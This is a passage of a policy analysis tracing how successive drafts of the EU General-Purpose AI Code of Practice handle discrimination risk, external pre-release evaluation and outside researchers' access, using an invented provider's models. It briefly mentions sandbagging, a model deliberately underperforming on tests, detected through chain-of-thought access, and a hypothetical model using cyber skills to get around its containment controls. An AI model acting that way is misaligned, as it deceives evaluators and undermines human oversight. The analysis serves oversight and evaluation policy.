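CDT overstates one of these gaps. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design. CDT concludes that this duty does not cover bias that comes from the underlying model. But a recruitment-software company can reduce such bias through design decisions, such as filtering the model's output, restricting what the model decides, or choosing a different model.

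Even so, that company would have limited information. The third draft required model providers to document how they had looked for identifiable biases in their data, but not to pass this on to the companies that build on their models. Providers had to share further information only where it was necessary for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A recruitment-software company can test its own product, but it cannot inspect the training data or compare its results with those of every other product built on the same model.

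The argument that only downstream companies can assess discrimination also conflicts with the second draft. In that draft, from December 2024, the chairs kept discrimination on a list of risks, and one criterion for the list was whether model providers could meaningfully assess the risk. The chairs deleted this and the other practical criteria in the third draft, explaining that such considerations may change and may depend on the signatory. They did not say that discrimination had failed to meet the criterion.

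The four sets of rules reduce the harm that the cut might do, but none of them generally requires a model provider to assess whether its model could cause large-scale illegal discrimination. The change from the second draft to the third therefore weakened the duty to assess this risk, even if the chairs' reading of "specific" is correct.

### The final text's two routes

The final text leaves discrimination off the list but more clearly requires signatories to search for other risks. Under Measure 2.1, signatories "will identify" systemic risks in two ways.

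One route to identifying systemic risks covers the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, which a provider must include. A provider whose model fails every biology test must still identify CBRN as a systemic risk and analyse it. The provider has some discretion over how much work to do, because the analysis should be proportionate to the risk. The third draft required at least one scenario for each selected risk, while Measure 2.2 of the final text leaves the number and detail of the scenarios to what is "appropriate".

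The other route is a search in three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It bases the list on five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It identifies which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

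Appendix 1.1 gives examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon" in the first step. They include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. The third draft's list did not include public mental health or the concentration of power. Signatories must also consider general research, what they know about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

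Suppose Provider X, the invented company from the previous section, has a new Model B that several recruitment companies plan to build on, and users of its older Model A have complained of biased rankings. X needs a good reason to leave discrimination off its initial list, because the appendix names it and the complaints concern a similar model. Once discrimination is on the list, X has to examine where the bias comes from and how far it could spread.

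X has most of its discretion in the third step. Under Appendix 1.2, a risk is systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. If Model A and much weaker models show the same bias, X can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. If the bias grows as models become more capable, as in the dialect research, X will find that much harder to argue.

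A provider has an incentive not to identify risks beyond those on the list. For each further risk it identifies, it must develop scenarios, run evaluations, model and estimate the risk, monitor it after release and decide whether it is acceptable. It may also have to bring in outside evaluators. The third draft created a similar incentive, because it required scenarios, analysis and a decision on acceptability for every selected risk, listed or not.

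### From "considering" to "identifying"

The second draft already had a list of additional risks, which included privacy infringements, surveillance and harm to democratic processes. Signatories would "commit to considering" these when they looked for further systemic risks. Taken alone, that phrase allowed a provider to read the list, decide that nothing on it applied and do nothing more.

"Will identify" requires a result, and Measure 2.1 sets out the steps for reaching it. A provider that finds no further risk must still have compiled a list and analysed its contents. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to report to the AI Office the measures and processes they have implemented, and the office can then ask why a risk was dropped. The office can also influence the search in advance, because providers must take into account relevant information it sends or publishes.

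The final text also brought back some language on rights and reach. Its sources of systemic risk include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", as well as a model's disregard for those rights. Reach was a criterion in the second draft, was missing from the third draft's list of characteristics, and returned in July as a contributing characteristic, so a risk may grow with the number of people a model reaches. This partly meets CDT's argument about scale, but specificity to high-impact capabilities is still an essential characteristic.

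The third draft listed the knowledge and views of "stakeholder groups likely to be affected" among the factors to consider when selecting other risks. Measure 2.1 does not name these groups, although a recital recognises the importance of involving representatives of civil society.

The final text is stricter on privacy than the second draft. Privacy never had its own entry on the mandatory lists, but a provider must now work through a defined process and reach a conclusion about it. The duty to assess discrimination was weakened sharply in March and partly restored in July. It is still weaker than in the first two drafts, because a provider may now conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

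The search for further risks will have made a practical difference if signatories' Frameworks contain a fifth risk with its own acceptance criteria. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, drew mainly on the final safety chapter to write an example framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework's stated aim is to address "potential catastrophic risks", and METR warns that it may not fully follow the Code. A company that adopted only that aim could miss part of what Measure 2.1 requires, because large-scale discrimination or loss of privacy can affect millions of people without being a catastrophe in the usual sense.

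## External evaluation before a model is released

Once a provider has identified a systemic risk, someone has to test how far the model could cause it. All four versions of the Code call for people outside the company to do some of this testing before release. They differ on which models and risks outsiders must examine, and on what a provider may do if it cannot find a suitable outside evaluator.

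The final text makes outside evaluation the default for every identified risk. A provider can skip it for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted model, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

### From general testing to selected risks

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient" testing by independent experts before they deployed a model with systemic risk. The testers could include the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". This testing was meant to assess risks and mitigations more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. The draft did not define "sufficient", and the broader Measure 17 applied only "as appropriate", especially to the most severe risks. The chairs asked readers what makes an evaluator suitable, when outside assessment would be counterproductive,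 and whether experts should be involved before or during training.

According to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, compulsory external audits would significantly tighten the AI Act, which does not provide for them. The article questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models, and noted that outside testers would learn a great deal about advanced technology that they would have to keep confidential. On the article's reading, the Commission could make the tests legally binding by approving the Code for the whole EU, but it lost that power in July 2026.

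Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was narrower. Outsiders had to carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment, but only for risks that met at least one of two conditions:

- The provider could not offer sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market.
- The provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment needed sensitive national-security information.

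Under the second draft, a provider with good internal evaluators could release a model without outside testing if it could show that the model added nothing new. The first draft contained no such exemption, although a provider might have tried to read one into the words "as appropriate". The second draft called for outside testing in fewer cases, but it was the first to set out what qualified someone as an outside assessor. The first draft had already asked providers to give evaluators enough time, model access and computing power.

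The chairs said they had received conflicting feedback. Providers said that the market for evaluators was still new and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and burdensome. They also feared that Measure 16.1 could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs responded by specifying when outside assessment was appropriate, which they considered consistent with Recital 114 of the Act.

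### The third draft's default

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment before release the default. Commitment II.11 required it "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Measure II.11.1 allowed this exemption only on the basis of a comparison with another model, so a new kind of model would still have needed outside assessment even if the provider's own test results were reassuring.

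The new default had less effect than two other changes, because the second draft had already put the burden of proof on the provider.

One change narrowed the range of models a provider could cite as evidence. The second draft allowed any model with systemic risk on the EU market, including a competitor's. The third draft accepted only a reference model whose safety-relevant characteristics the provider could see well enough. It assumed that providers could do so for their own models and for fully open-source ones, whose parameters, code and training data are all public.

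The other change affected how many risks needed outside assessment. In the second draft, a provider compared its model with others one risk at a time. In the third, the provider compared the model as a whole. If the model failed that comparison, it needed outside assessment for every identified risk, including those where it was no more dangerous than its predecessor.

The chairs also loosened the duty in three ways:

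- They added an exemption for "safely derived models", which a provider makes directly from an accepted model, for example by compressing it. The chairs asked for critical feedback on this, because they feared that too broad a definition of similar models would open "a big loop-hole".
- They dropped the condition about missing expertise. A provider with no biologists of its own had needed outside help under the second draft, even for a model that added no biological risk. This loss was small, since the third draft required every evaluation team to be qualified, and a provider without qualified staff would have had to find some.
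- They delayed the duty until 2 November 2025, to give providers time to find assessors.

Overall, the third draft tightened the duty to use external evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this part of the draft, though it criticised much of the rest. The final text dropped the third draft's three-month grace period, so the duty applied from August 2025, along with the rest of the safety chapter.

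### What Appendix 3.5 requires

The final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, moved the duty of external evaluation from its own commitment to Appendix 3.5. The duty kept its force, because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate their models "as specified in Appendix 3". The appendix's wording is also firm, since signatories "will ensure" that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, in addition to the provider's internal ones.

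Appendix 3 applies whenever a provider carries out a full risk assessment. The provider must do this before placing a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but a major upgrade to a released model could require new external tests.

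The appendix does not apply to the lighter checks that a provider runs during development. A provider could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before this rule required outside testing. The first draft required testing before "deployment", which arguably included internal use. From the second draft on, testing had to take place before the model was placed on the market.

In its Model Report, the provider must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must state whether and how their input informed the decision to release the model. If no outside evaluator took part, it must show which exception applied.

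These rules let the AI Office see when an evaluation is missing, though perhaps only after the model is released. A provider that the office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model, but the interim report does not have to include the evaluators' own reports.

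### How a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer

Appendix 2 of the final text sets out the comparison that can exempt a model from outside evaluation. A provider has to complete it separately for each risk:

1. **Find a reference model.** The reference must have been on the market before the safety chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report.
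2. **Check what the provider knows about it.** The provider needs sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The appendix assumes this for the provider's own models. It also does so where the provider has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. **Look for warning signs.** There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
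4. **Compare the scenarios.** After identifying the new model's risks, the provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
5. **Compare the scores.** On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
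6. **Compare everything else.** No known difference between the models, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, may make a material increase in risk reasonably foreseeable. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in the Model Report.

The rule for older models is the weakest point in this procedure. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Without this rule, providers would have had nothing to compare their first new models with, because no model had completed the Code's process when the Code was published. But the rule treats the older model's risks as acceptable without requiring evidence that they are. Only the third step can exclude a dangerous reference model, and only if someone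 has noticed a problem.

The third draft had a similar rule with an earlier cut-off of 2 May 2025. Moving the cut-off to July allowed models released in the intervening ten weeks to serve as references without a full assessment.

The final test is looser than the third draft's in other respects too. Under the third draft's Measure II.11.1, every relevant score had to be no higher than the reference model's, and the new model could not have additional capabilities, tools or types of input and output. The final text allows such additions unless they make a material increase in risk foreseeable.

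Other changes made the test stricter. The third draft ruled out a reference model only if someone had "shown" it to have material flaws, while the final text rules one out if there are reasonable grounds for concern. Under the final text, if a reference model loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete every step that the new model had skipped. The third draft's measures on similar and derived models contain no such deadline.

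Small gains could add up over several releases. Suppose a provider releases five models, each scoring two points higher on a cyber test than the one before. If each can serve as the reference for the next, the fifth could score ten points above the original reference model even though no outsider has tested the series. Whether the appendix permits this is unclear. A reference model released after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment", and the provider could argue that a model with a valid exemption has done so. The AI Office could reply that Appendix 2.2 describes exempted steps as parts of the full assessment that a provider may later have to complete. The safety margin gives some protection, but the appendix does not explicitly require a comparison with the first model in the chain.

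### Models A and B under each version

Provider X, the invented company from earlier sections, has had Model A on the EU market since April 2025 and now wants to release Model B. The table shows invented scores for both models, out of 100, on tests for the four specified risks. A higher score means a more dangerous ability or tendency.

| Risk | Model A | Model B | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
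|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 61 | 61 | Probably exempt | Outside assessment | Probably exempt |
| Cyber offence | 34 | 58 | Outside assessment, unless a rival's model is as risky | Outside assessment | Outside evaluation |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 44 | Probably exempt | Outside assessment | Probably exempt |
| Loss of control | 22 | 23 | Depends on X's evidence | Outside assessment | Depends on the effect of B's cyber skills |

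The first draft is not in the table because it didn't distinguish between risks in this way. It would have required X to get "sufficient" outside testing of Model B, and X could have had only the cyber risk tested and argued that this was enough.

Under the second draft, X could probably have avoided outside assessment for biology and manipulation if it had its own experts. It might also have avoided outside assessment for cyber offence. If a rival's model on the EU market scored 60 on the same cyber test, X could have argued that B added no risk beyond what was already available. X would have needed sufficient evidence, which a published score alone might not have provided, but Measure 16.1 did not require X to know how the rival's model worked.

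The final text makes that argument very difficult. X cannot inspect the parameters of a rival's closed model, so under the appendix X is not presumed to have sufficient visibility into it. X would have to compare B with A instead, and B's cyber score is far too high.

The third draft would have led to the most outside testing. Model B would have failed the whole-model comparison on its cyber score alone, so outsiders would have had to assess all four risks. If Model A had come out in June 2025 instead of April, the third draft would have required it to go through the Code's process before it could serve as a reference, but the final text would not have.

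Loss of control is the hardest case under the final text. B scores only one point higher than A, and X could call the difference negligible. But although X compares each risk separately, it must still consider how the risks are connected. B is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which might also help it get around the controls meant to contain it. If it is reasonably foreseeable that this skill materially increases the risk, B fails the sixth step and needs outside evaluation for loss of control too.

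The final text requires outsiders to examine fewer risks than the third draft did. There is a reasonable case for this, because skilled evaluators are scarce and their time is best spent on what has changed. But this means nobody outside X has to check its biology result. The exemption depends on benchmarks that X may run itself, and if X's staff failed to draw out everything B could do, B could be more capable than the model it is compared with and still get the same score.

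### Assessments and evaluations

The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text calls only for external model evaluations. An assessment includes the model tests done in an evaluation, but also covers how a harm could come about, how likely and severe it would be, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators might confirm that Model B broke into a simulated company network in 58 of 100 attempts. Under the final text, X's own staff can decide what this means for real companies and whether the risk is acceptable. Under the third draft, independent assessors would also have been expected to examine at least part of that reasoning. This matters because experts who agree on a test result can still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

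But the loss is smaller than the wording suggests. The third draft's glossary defined "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list that sets "the minimum required". A provider could have argued that model evaluations were that minimum and commissioned nothing else. That reading was not absurd, although the AI Office would have had a good case against it, since the same draft described risk analysis as a way to understand a risk's severity and probability. The second draft had been flexible too, because it called for outsiders to carry out only the "relevant parts" of the assessment.

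The final text also uses "model evaluations" broadly, to cover attempts to make the model misbehave, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour, and must assess how well the safeguards work when someone tries to defeat them. The final text reduced the duty mainly by no longer requiring outsiders to examine the provider's estimate of the risk and its decision to accept it.

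### Who tests the model, and with what

Evaluators need enough time and access to more than the public version of a model. Otherwise, they may miss its dangerous abilities and report that it is harmless.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Significant knowledge of the risk; evaluation experience where relevant | The same, judged by listed qualifications | The same, with the list now only indicative |
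| AI Office's role | Could test models or recognise assessors | Could recognise assessors | Support for smaller providers |
| Access | "Sufficient" | Lowest level that allows rigorous testing | "Adequate", with examples of deep access |
| Time | "Sufficient" | 20 business days "could" indicate enough | 20 business days "is appropriate" for most risks |
| Protection from retaliation | Before and after release | After release | After release |

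Stakeholders had complained that the second draft said too little about expertise, access and time. The third draft therefore required several members of each team to have at least one of three qualifications: relevant research or engineering experience, a published or widely used evaluation of the risk, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. In the final text, these qualifications are only indications of expertise, and equivalent experience counts in newer fields.

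This is formally a looser standard, but because more evaluators qualify, a provider will find it harder to claim that no suitable one was available.

The final text is stronger on evaluators' access to the model. The third draft required providers to give evaluators the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous work. The final text drops this instruction and lists several kinds of access that may be appropriate. Evaluators may need to see the model's written reasoning and the internal signals it computes while producing an answer. They may also need the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in testing may comply once someone removes its safety training.

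Deep access creates a security risk, so providers must protect the model during the tests. Contractors who could read or alter unreleased parameters may have to undergo background checks. An evaluator who needs confidential business information must agree to protect it. The chairs added this condition in the third draft after providers said they might have to work with evaluators who would not respect trade secrets.

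Both later versions give 20 business days only as an example, but the final wording is firmer. A provider that allows five days for a new and difficult test would have to explain why the usual period did not apply. The evaluators must also have enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

The third draft defined an independent assessor as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. This was a clear improvement on the second draft, which asked only for "sufficient levels of independence", but it leaves unclear when payment creates dependence. A provider can presumably pay for a test without making the evaluator dependent on it, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one provider would have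 trouble meeting the definition.

Later drafts, however, reduced evaluators' protection from retaliation. The second draft guaranteed that outside assessors could report their results independently and would not lose access to models as punishment. From the third draft on, the explicit ban on retaliation covers only testing after release. Under the final text, evaluators who test a model before release keep some control over the publication of their findings, and the provider may not store or analyse their test data without permission. But Appendix 3.5 does not prevent a provider from dropping a critical evaluator before its next release.

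### When a provider finds no evaluator

The exemption for providers that cannot find an external assessor has existed since the second draft. Under that draft, a provider had to make a good-faith effort to find one. If it failed, it could rely on its internal assessment and explain the absence of an external assessor in its Model Report.

The third draft required "best efforts" and gave a public call of at least two weeks as an example. It also added a requirement that a provider using the exemption take into account the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. The final text keeps this requirement, lengthens the example of a public call to 20 business days, and requires the provider to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

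In practice, a provider has to start early. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing would take 40 business days, or about eight weeks, plus any time needed for contracts. A provider that waits until the last month before a release could hardly claim to have searched early.

One change of wording may help providers. The exemption applied in the third draft if a provider failed to "identify" a qualified assessor, but in the final text it applies if the provider fails to "appoint" one. A provider that found a qualified assessor but could not agree on a price might therefore try to claim the exemption under the final text, which it could hardly have done under the third draft. The AI Office could respond that a provider offering unreasonable terms has not genuinely searched.

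The consequence of a failed search is also hard to enforce. Suppose X finds no cyber evaluator and its own tests put Model B just below the level of risk X considers unacceptable. The appendix does not say how much X should adjust for the missing evaluation. Taking the uncertainty seriously might mean delaying the release or adding safeguards, but X could acknowledge the uncertainty, widen its safety margin slightly and release the model anyway.

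### The dispute over mandatory testing

Industry opposition continued after the third draft. One lobbying submission on that draft argued that the Code should encourage external evaluation instead of requiring it. It noted that the Act does not prescribe a testing method, that few outside experts could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that there were still no well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. The final text still requires external evaluation unless an exception applies.

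The legal objection has some merit, because the Act allows internal testing. But a provider that dislikes the requirement can decline to sign the Code and try to show the AI Office that its internal tests are adequate.

The fear of pre-approval is harder to support. Outside testing can delay a release, but none of the four versions lets an outside evaluator veto one. In the second draft, the chairs stressed that providers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and that the results were due only at the time of release. A provider did have to record any disagreement in its Model Report. Under the final text, it instead has to report whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision, so a provider that overrules them still has to give some explanation.

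The industry's strongest objection is the shortage of evaluators, particularly for biological and nuclear risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The shortage justifies an exception for providers that cannot find an evaluator, but it is a weaker argument for making all external testing voluntary, because evaluators have little reason to hire and train staff if no provider has to use them. The exemption in Appendix 3.5 accounts for the shortage while preserving demand for evaluators.

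The chairs say less in their explanations about another weakness, which is that the provider chooses its own evaluator and may prefer one that is qualified but undemanding. The first two drafts named the AI Office as a possible tester, which could have limited this problem. Stakeholders objected, and in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the chairs replied that they had never meant the office to have a necessary role before release. Under the final text, the office has no part in choosing or approving evaluators.

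The AI Office can still run its own evaluations under the Act, and it asked about independent external evaluations in its first information requests, in August 2026. Providers that relied on one of the exceptions may now have to justify that decision to the AI Office, which had no say in it.

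## Outside researchers' access after release

All four versions of the Code also provide for outside testing once a model is on the market. The testers are often academics who choose their own questions, and they may find problems that a few weeks of testing before release missed. The second draft offered broad access to the public version of a model. The final text offers deeper access, but only to evaluators the provider selects and only for some risks.

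### The safe harbour of December 2024

Measure 16.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required "sufficient exploratory assessment" by outsiders after release. A provider that kept its model closed had to create a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Without one, a researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a model may breach the provider's terms of use, and the provider could close her account or sue her.

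The safe harbour included "secure and non-restrictive access" to deployed models, but the draft did not define "non-restrictive". It could have meant that providers should turn few applicants away, or that anyone they admitted could run almost any test. Either way, researchers had to follow rules of engagement, and providers could keep safeguards against misuse. Providers also had to let researchers publish, as long as the researchers followed a responsible disclosure framework, which involves telling the company about a flaw before telling the public.

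A provider could instead release its model under a free and open-source licence. If it published the parameters without a fully open licence, it had to facilitate research on the model.

Three of the measure's six KPIs were specific enough to check easily:

- The provider gives researchers access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances.
- It lets them publish their findings after a 60-day notice period.
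- It runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders with money or computing power for finding flaws.

Both deadlines appeared only in the KPIs, and the measure itself only encouraged bug bounties. When the chairs dropped all KPIs in March 2025, they removed the two proposed deadlines but no duty that providers had to researchers. The 30-day limit on granting access never came back in any form, so a provider can now take months to answer an application without missing a deadline in the Code.

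### The research programme of March 2025

According to the chairs, few people objected to the first draft's rule on testing after release, but the later phrase "non-restrictive access" raised concerns among stakeholders. In response, the chairs dropped the phrase in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and made clear that access through an API was enough. An API is an interface through which a researcher's own software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers.

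Measure II.11.2 required each provider to set up a research programme covering both the version on the market and models "without certain mitigations", such as base models and helpful-only models. Base models have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and helpful-only models have been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. The programme had to include free API credits for legitimate, non-commercial research related to systemic risks.

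The change gave providers clear permission to be selective, but it also required them to give researchers access to models that the public never sees. Under the second draft, researchers would have had access only to deployed models, so a researcher studying cyberattacks might have learned mostly how often the model refused to help.

### Three kinds of access in the final text

In the final text, by Samwald and colleagues, the duty moved to Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

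1. the most capable version of the model on the market with regard to the risk in question;
2. that version's chains of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering, if they are available;
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, along with any available chains of thought.

This made the requirement for depth of access stricter. A provider could have complied with the third draft by removing one filter and leaving the rest, but the word "fewest" rules that out. However, a provider does not have to build a helpful-only version just for this purpose.

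Access to chains of thought is new, and it helps because how a model reached its final answer can be hard to tell from the answer itself. OpenAI reports that giving several outside organisations direct access to chains of thought allowed them to identify cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Some of these cases might have been impossible to detect from the answers alone.

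The provider can give access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the parameters. Publishing only the ordinary version's parameters would not be enough if the provider also has a version with fewer safeguards.

The final text covers a narrower range of research. Measure 3.5 is part of the analysis that a provider carries out for each systemic risk it has identified, and it defines access in terms of that risk. A researcher who suspects a risk that the provider has considered and dropped, such as large-scale discrimination, therefore has no clear claim to access. Under the third draft, she could have argued that her work was "related to systemic risks" regardless of the provider's conclusion.

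### Who chooses the researchers

The provider selects the researchers under every version. The third draft required the provider to publish "clear and transparent" criteria that reflected relevant work or academic experience. The final text requires only "suitable" criteria and lets the provider apply different criteria, and admit different numbers of people, for each kind of access.

Different access rules for different versions of a model make sense, since a helpful-only version, which helps with any request, is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a provider could admit fifty people to the public version and two to the helpful-only version, and claim that both numbers were adequate. Measure 3.5 gives rejected applicants no right to an appeal or to reasons. The published criteria help a little, because applicants can show the AI Office that they met the criteria and were still turned away.

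The third draft reserved free credits for non-commercial research. The final text is broader in this respect because it requires providers to give free access to any evaluator they select, which could include a small testing company.

### How long a provider can hold back findings

In both later versions, the measure itself limits publication delays. The third draft required providers to have a disclosure process with an agreed timeline of at most 30 days from notification. The final text bars providers from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings.

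Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on Monday 1 June 2026. She could have published after 31 July under the second draft's KPI. The third draft's limit would have expired on 1 July, and the final text's limit expires on 13 July, or slightly later if there are public holidays. The final text is weaker than the third draft but stricter than the second, whose deadline was longer and only a KPI.

The exception allowing longer delays also became broader. The third draft allowed a longer delay only if publication would significantly increase systemic risks. The final text allows one when it is "exceptionally necessary" and gives a material increase in the risk as an example, so a provider could give other reasons. It sets no upper limit on the extended delay. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a working method for extracting weapons instructions should stay private until the provider has fixed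 the vulnerability. However, the provider first decides whether the case is exceptional, and it has an interest in delaying findings that make its product look bad.

### Protection from retaliation

The second draft left the rules of engagement largely to the provider, which could have made them strict enough to catch almost any serious test. The third draft replaced them with four fixed conditions, and the final text has five. A provider may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing their findings, as long as they:

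- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider expressly permits it;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do access such data, collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
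- do not use their findings to threaten the provider, its users or others in the value chain, though disclosure under an agreed policy and timeline does not count as a threat;
- follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, including the time limit on publication.

The condition on public safety is the new one. A provider might use it against a researcher who gets a model to write working attack code, even if the code never leaves her laboratory. She could answer that recording a dangerous output is different from using it, but she would be safer if the text said so explicitly. The condition on user data became easier to meet. The third draft allowed intentional access only with each user's explicit consent and required evaluators to report any such data immediately.

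The protection covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the provider has selected. Someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account probably cannot rely on it. The second draft's safe harbour covered "external assessors" in general, so an uninvited researcher who followed the published rules would have had a better claim to protection.

Providers gained some freedom over test data. The third draft barred them from storing and analysing researchers' inputs and outputs without express permission. Measure 3.5 lets them do so to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but they may not train models on the data unless the evaluators agree. The training ban protects the tests, since a model that has learned the questions may score as safe without being any safer. The looser rule on analysis lets providers fix a weakness as soon as they see a serious attack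 in their logs, but it also lets them see their critics' unpublished work.

### A university researcher tests Model B

Suppose a university researcher wants to study how well Model B, a new model from the fictional Provider X, can carry out cyberattacks, and later how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. She could not herself enforce the Code against X, but she could tell the AI Office if X broke its commitments. The table shows what she could ask for.

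| Request | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the public version for cyber risk | Yes, under X's rules of engagement | Yes, through the research programme | Yes, if X selects her |
| Read its chains of thought | Not required | Not required | Yes, if available |
| Test a version with fewer safeguards | Not required | Yes, but X may set stricter criteria | Yes, if X selects her for it |
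| Pay nothing | Not required | Yes, if non-commercial | Yes |
| Get access by a deadline | 30 days, as a KPI | No deadline | No deadline |
| Test for biological risk | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The last row reflects the final text's exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which neither earlier draft applied to testing after release. Model B scores the same as Model A on biology, so X probably doesn't have to let anyone test Model B for that risk. The researcher could ask to test Model A instead, but the Act's grace period covers Model A until August 2027, so X might not have to open either model to outside biology tests before then.

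This exemption is the clearest reduction in the duty. There is a case for sparing a provider a second costly evaluation when nothing relevant has changed, but it is weaker after release because exploratory research is meant to find what the provider didn't foresee.

### The argument over open-ended access

Industry wanted companies to keep more control over evaluators' access than the second draft allowed. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets, went far beyond current practice. Companies typically admitted selected assessors under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. The paper called for the Code to recognise other approaches, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

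Objections continued after the third draft narrowed the wording in March. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional after release as well as before it. It also proposed letting outsiders contribute to the provider's internal tests. Some technology industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

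The security concern is legitimate, and both later versions address it by letting providers set stricter criteria for their least protected models. The proposed substitutes are less convincing. A bug bounty pays for the kinds of flaw the company chooses, and a disclosure policy is of little use to someone without access to the model. Researchers who contribute to an internal test depend on the provider to run it and interpret the results.

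Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has asked for future versions of the Code to give more detailed guidance on evaluations before and after release, including "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators".

Independent access matters most where providers do little testing before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the public summary of its Framework under the Code, describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that measures such as post-deployment monitoring may address this risk better than pre-deployment evaluations. If that is right, outsiders need access to the released model to check whether the monitoring works.

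### What signatories have opened so far

Anthropic already runs a programme for outside researchers, but it offers less than Measure 3.5 requires. Successful applicants receive $1,000 in API credits, or more in rare cases, for work on AI safety topics that the company considers a high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). The credits cover only its standard models. Anthropic gives access to non-public models only to a very limited number of partners who test before release.

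Participants must also follow the ordinary usage policy, even when their research consists of trying to make the model break it. If too many of their prompts violate the policy, Anthropic takes its usual enforcement action. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that person. Those who study ways around safeguards can apply to a separate bug bounty. The company may reject an application for any reason and does not explain individual rejections.

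If this programme were Anthropic's only route for outside researchers, it would fall short of the final text on access to the model version with the fewest mitigations, and probably on protection from technical retaliation. That does not prove a breach, because the programme is older than the final text, Anthropic does not present it as a way of complying with the Code, and the company could give selected evaluators deeper access under separate agreements.

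OpenAI has shown that deeper access is practical by having cybersecurity and biosafety organisations test its models with and without safety mitigations, under security controls. But OpenAI can arrange such tests with partners it already knows, whereas Measure 3.5 requires published criteria so that others can apply.

A year after the final text appeared, the AI Office was still working out who should count as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July 2026, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. Firm requirements would make it harder for a provider to give access only to undemanding evaluators. They could also shut out academics if the office designs them mainly for professional testing companies.

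## Reporting serious incidents

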